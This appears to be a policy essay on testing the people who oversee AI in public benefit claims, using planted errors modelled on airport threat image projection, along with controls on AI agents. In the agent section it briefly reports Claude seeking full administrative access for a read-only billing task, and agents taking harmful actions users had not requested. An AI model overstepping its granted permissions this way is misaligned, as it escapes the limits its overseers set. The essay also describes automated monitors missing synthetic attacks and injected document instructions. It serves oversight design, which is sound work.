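The US government has used a measure similar to a contractual minimum catch rate for airport screening. Many X-ray machines have threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the "threat" button, the machine shows whether the threat was fictional. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that it also displays a message when the screener misses a fictional threat.

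In 2012 private companies screened passengers at 16 US airports under contract to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, TSA reviewed each contractor every month against ten measures, including the share of planted TIP images detected. TSA set acceptable levels, and a contractor that fell short could face corrective action or lose the contract. The detection rates are secret, and GAO's only example of corrective action concerned the protection of sensitive information, so it is unclear whether any contractor was penalised for missing planted images. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2014) reports that TSA later began monitoring how private screeners performed compared with federal ones.

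There is also good evidence that screeners who score better on planted images are more likely to find real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half.

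However, screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, fewer than their TIP scores suggested. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. A catch rate from planted errors is therefore better for comparing teams, or one team over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

TIP scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

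### Running a seeded-error test

#### Choosing the errors

The agency should begin with mistakes the AI has made, which it can find in successful appeals and in cases that specialists have decided again. It can then add other likely kinds of mistake. To test an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs, such as figures from an earlier period, from another company, or with transposed digits. The equivalents in a sickness claim would be an expired certificate, another claimant's certificate and a wrong date.

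Some planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. People may do better or worse than these systems, but a reviewer who checks only what is on the screen will not notice a missing doctor's letter, and a test made up entirely of wrong dates would not reveal that weakness.

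Two specialists should agree on the right answer to each case before it enters the test. If they disagree, the case is unsuitable for scoring, though it may be useful in training.

#### Hiding them

Test cases have to look like ordinary work and arrive at an ordinary rate. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software was set to put a planted image in 2.9 per cent of bags. In the claims example, 100 planted errors over 20 working days would come to five a day among 300 adverse recommendations, or 1.7 per cent. The agency would also add five correct recommendations a day that look odd, such as a refusal based on an unusual but valid rule, so that reviewers could not pass by rejecting everything strange.

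The agency should insert the errors before the software decides which cases go to a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, but the software sends them only half the errors. The company could truthfully report a catch rate of 80 per cent while 60 per cent of errors reached claimants.

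Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, depending on how the organisation conducts and explains the monitoring. The contracting agency could reduce this risk by using the test scores to judge the company and using individual reviewers' results only for feedback.

#### Protecting real people

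The agency should never put an error into a real person's claim. It can build test claims from closed ones by changing the names, dates and medical details. The software must hold back every decision on a test claim, and keep these claims out of payment records, official statistics and the data used to train the AI. Before the test starts, someone should send a few test claims through to check that the software holds back the decisions.

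Airports have a similar safeguard. After a screener responds to a planted image, the machine removes it and the screener has to inspect the real bag again. The claims agency must also keep test cases from delaying real ones, so the clause reserves ten places a day for test cases.

#### Scoring and repeating

The test produces two scores, the share of planted errors that reviewers correct and the share of correct test cases that they wrongly change. If a reviewer spots an expired certificate but enters another wrong date, the agency should record separately that the reviewer noticed the error but did not correct it. Many tests leave out the second score. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and Buser and colleagues could not, because the airport's system did not distinguish them from justified rejections of bags.

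The agency should repeat the test after every substantial model change. The new model may make different mistakes, so specialists should check a sample of its output and update the set of errors used in the test. *Beyond accuracy* recommends using fixed model versions when comparing AI systems. That would help here too, because if the developer updates the model halfway through a test, nobody will know which version the score applies to.

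### Reading the score

A test gives only an estimate of the true catch rate. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that reasonably fit a result. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 62 of 100 errors caught, *p* is 0.62 and the formula gives 0.616 ± 0.093, or about 52 to 71 per cent.

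| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval | Compared with a required 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% | Unclear |
| 62 of 100 | 62% | 52–71% | Below |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% | Unclear |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 80–93% | Above |

A company that catches 62 of 100 errors has missed the 80 per cent threshold by more than bad luck can easily explain. If the contract had required 70 per cent, the agency would need more evidence before calling the result a breach, because a company with a true rate of 70 per cent could also score 62. A score of 16 out of 20 meets the 80 per cent threshold, but a team that usually misses two errors in five could get the same score by chance.

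A simple pass mark can be unfair to a good company. If the contract requires reviewers to catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors each month, a team with a true catch rate of 90 per cent would fail in about 38 per cent of months by chance.

With 100 planted errors and a required rate of 80 per cent, the agency could instead treat a score of 72 or less as a failure and 88 or more as a clear pass. It would combine any score in between with the next month's. A team whose true rate is 80 per cent would fail a given test only about 3 per cent of the time, while one whose true rate is 60 per cent would almost always fail. But over twelve monthly tests, the 80 per cent team would have about a one in three chance of failing at least once, so the clause reserves heavier penalties for a second failure.

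The same formula works for wrongful changes. If reviewers change 6 of the 100 correct test cases, the interval is about 3 to 12 per cent. That range includes the 10 per cent limit, so the agency cannot tell whether reviewers meet it. The true rate in ordinary work is probably lower, since the agency chose test cases that looked odd.

One month's test is too small to rank the reviewers, because each of the eight would see only about 12 planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 images per screener for even a rough comparison, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum reliability the researchers recommend when a score affects someone's job.

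The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the test will overstate the detection rate for real errors, and a larger test won't correct this.

### Who tests AI reviewers now

Regulators have started to recommend such tests. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidelines suggest recurring "mystery-shopping actions", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The guidelines were complete by July 2025, according to the Dutch government's Digital Government website. The ICO lists mystery shopping as an option to consider, so an organisation could follow the rest of its guidance without doing any, and neither regulator sets a pass mark.

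Anthropic's planted-command study is the clearest example from a company, but it tested paid participants once rather than checking staff regularly. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) looked for tests of the people who review AI agents' work inside leading AI companies. Outside testers had planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors missed, but nobody had run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which ran the monitor tests and so has an interest in more testing, but their proposal also has a precedent outside aviation. US clinical laboratories face sanctions if they do not process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

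No government buyer appears to have published a contract that sets a minimum catch rate for people reviewing AI. TSA's screening contracts are the nearest equivalent.

### Terms for AI agents

Reviewers cannot approve every step of an AI agent that takes thousands of actions a day. Suppose the claims company replaces its AI with an agent that opens documents, writes to doctors and schedules payments, taking 10,000 actions a day. At 54 seconds each, approving them all would take 150 hours of reviewers' time each day. The contract therefore has to specify which actions need a person's approval and what limits apply to the others.

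#### Approval according to risk

The most obvious approach is to let routine actions through and send risky ones to a person. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, built a tool that did this for a coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a small model approved the 90 per cent of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions the tool caught.

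There is more evidence on automated checks that block risky actions. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4 per cent of the sessions with the automated check. The comparison was not randomised, so people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm.

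The automated check at first missed 12 per cent of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research in tests, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it, so a buyer should still limit what the agent can do when the check fails.

Some attacks hide instructions in the documents an agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newest models with the check switched on. The software developer Simon Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved this problem, but remains doubtful. Some caution is justified, because the 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the true success rate would be about 0.5 per cent if the attempts were independent, but about 5 per cent if the repeats of each scenario always turned out alike.

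#### Limits on permissions

The safest limit is to give the agent access only to what it needs. An agent that cannot change a claimant's bank details will not redirect a payment, even if its reviewer is not paying attention. Anthropic describes a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent, as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

People also loosen limits that get in their way. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The claims contract should therefore let only the agency widen the agent's permissions, and require a log of every change. The agent can also try to use more access than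 its task needs. At Anthropic, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing.

#### Actions that people can reverse

Reviewers can correct an error after the agent has acted if the action is reversible and they find the error in time. For example, the claims agent could schedule a payment to stop in two working days instead of stopping it immediately.

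The length of the delay should depend on how quickly people respond. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run, so a one-hour delay would not have helped. They propose measuring the time from the agent's action to the fix, which a buyer could also do during a seeded-error test. Nobody seems to have published a trial that measures how much harm such delays prevent.

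#### Sampled review

Finally, people can review a random sample of what the agent did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in random samples of AI-generated work, including how severe each defect was and how long it took to discover. Without a random sample, reviewers see mainly what an automated monitor has selected. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of them.

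Sampling measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. If the claims company reviews 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1.3 per cent, or about 130 of the agent's 10,000 actions a day. The company should therefore use sampling to check whether its other controls work, and not rely on sampling to stop a particular mistake.

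### Green's alternative: evidence before adoption

A catch rate in a contract usually takes effect after the agency has chosen the system. Green proposes asking for evidence earlier. Under his "institutional oversight" for high-stakes government algorithms, an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, and then get public approval.

The first part of the justification concerns the decision itself. Green would rule out some uses, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, he considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which he judges by rigorous tests, transparency and the stakes.

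| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

In the claims example, reading an end date from a certificate needs almost no discretion, so Green's approach would let a well-tested AI do it with little supervision. He warns that too much human involvement in such decisions could make them worse. Judging whether a claimant had a good excuse for applying late needs much more discretion, and a person should do it. An agency might therefore have to split one product's work between people and the AI.

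If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who will do the job. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if the experiments suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring the decisions and the oversight after adoption.

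The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as they already do for regulations.

Testing before signing, as Green proposes, is better than testing only afterwards, because a system is much easier to reject before staff and claimants depend on it. A buyer can achieve part of this without new legislation by paying for a short trial and awarding the full contract only if reviewers pass. Reviewers may do better in a laboratory than at work, though, because they know someone is watching. The next model update can also make the evidence out of date, so the agency would still need a catch rate in the contract. And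 a city council could approve a report because it is well written, as a procurement team might with a questionnaire.

Green also argues that if a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of police face recognition, better reviewers will only make it harder to oppose. A seeded-error test can show whether people correct a system's mistakes, but it cannot settle the political question of whether to use the system at all.

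### Objections to testing reviewers

#### Cost

Suppose that writing and checking a test case takes half an hour of a specialist's time at $50 an hour. Two hundred cases a month would cost $5,000, or $60,000 a year, as much as one more reviewer. That is between 2 and 3 per cent of a contract worth about $2.5 million, and the agency could reduce it by reusing some cases or testing every quarter. The expense seems reasonable for decisions that can stop someone's income for a month, though even a reduced cost would be a waste for a tool that suggests meeting times.

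#### Small vendors

Small contracts are harder to test this way. If a vendor handles only 20 adverse recommendations a day, 100 planted errors a month would make up a fifth of the workload, and reviewers would soon notice. The agency could plant two errors a week and wait a year for a result, or combine results from several customers with similar reviewers. The agency should also pay for the test, so that the cost does not discourage small companies from bidding. A small vendor with good reviewers might welcome the test as a way to compete with a better-known company.

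#### Gaming

Airport screening also shows that covert tests can be compromised. At San Francisco International Airport, TSA officials and the private screening company compromised nearly a year of tests by following undercover testers on surveillance cameras and radioing their descriptions to screeners, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*. TSA headquarters also compromised a round of the inspector general's covert tests in 2006, when it sent airports an e-mail describing the testers' methods (Defense Daily).

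The agency should therefore keep the schedule and answers secret from the claims company, and plant errors continuously so that the company cannot bring in extra reviewers just for the test. The company's software might still identify test cases, for example by a block of new claimant numbers. The agency can check for this by comparing how long reviewers spend on test cases and ordinary ones.

Honest tests are also of little use if nobody acts on the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that TSA had become better at covert testing, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses it found had not fully worked. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that in 2026 TSA had still not responded to a classified report on screening failures after five months. A contract should set a deadline for fixing problems as well as for testing.

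#### Buyers without expertise

A benefits agency already employs people who can decide a claim correctly, and the statistics need only one formula, but a small town that buys a complex system may lack both the specialists and the time. For a similar problem in aviation, Britain has an outside company, QinetiQ, create and manage the planted images for cabin baggage screening (QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*). Governments could likewise share the cost of a library of test claims, although the risk that vendors will learn the answers grows as more buyers use it.

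A large vendor may refuse to accept a catch rate requirement from a buyer with little bargaining power, but the buyer can still test any reviewers it employs.
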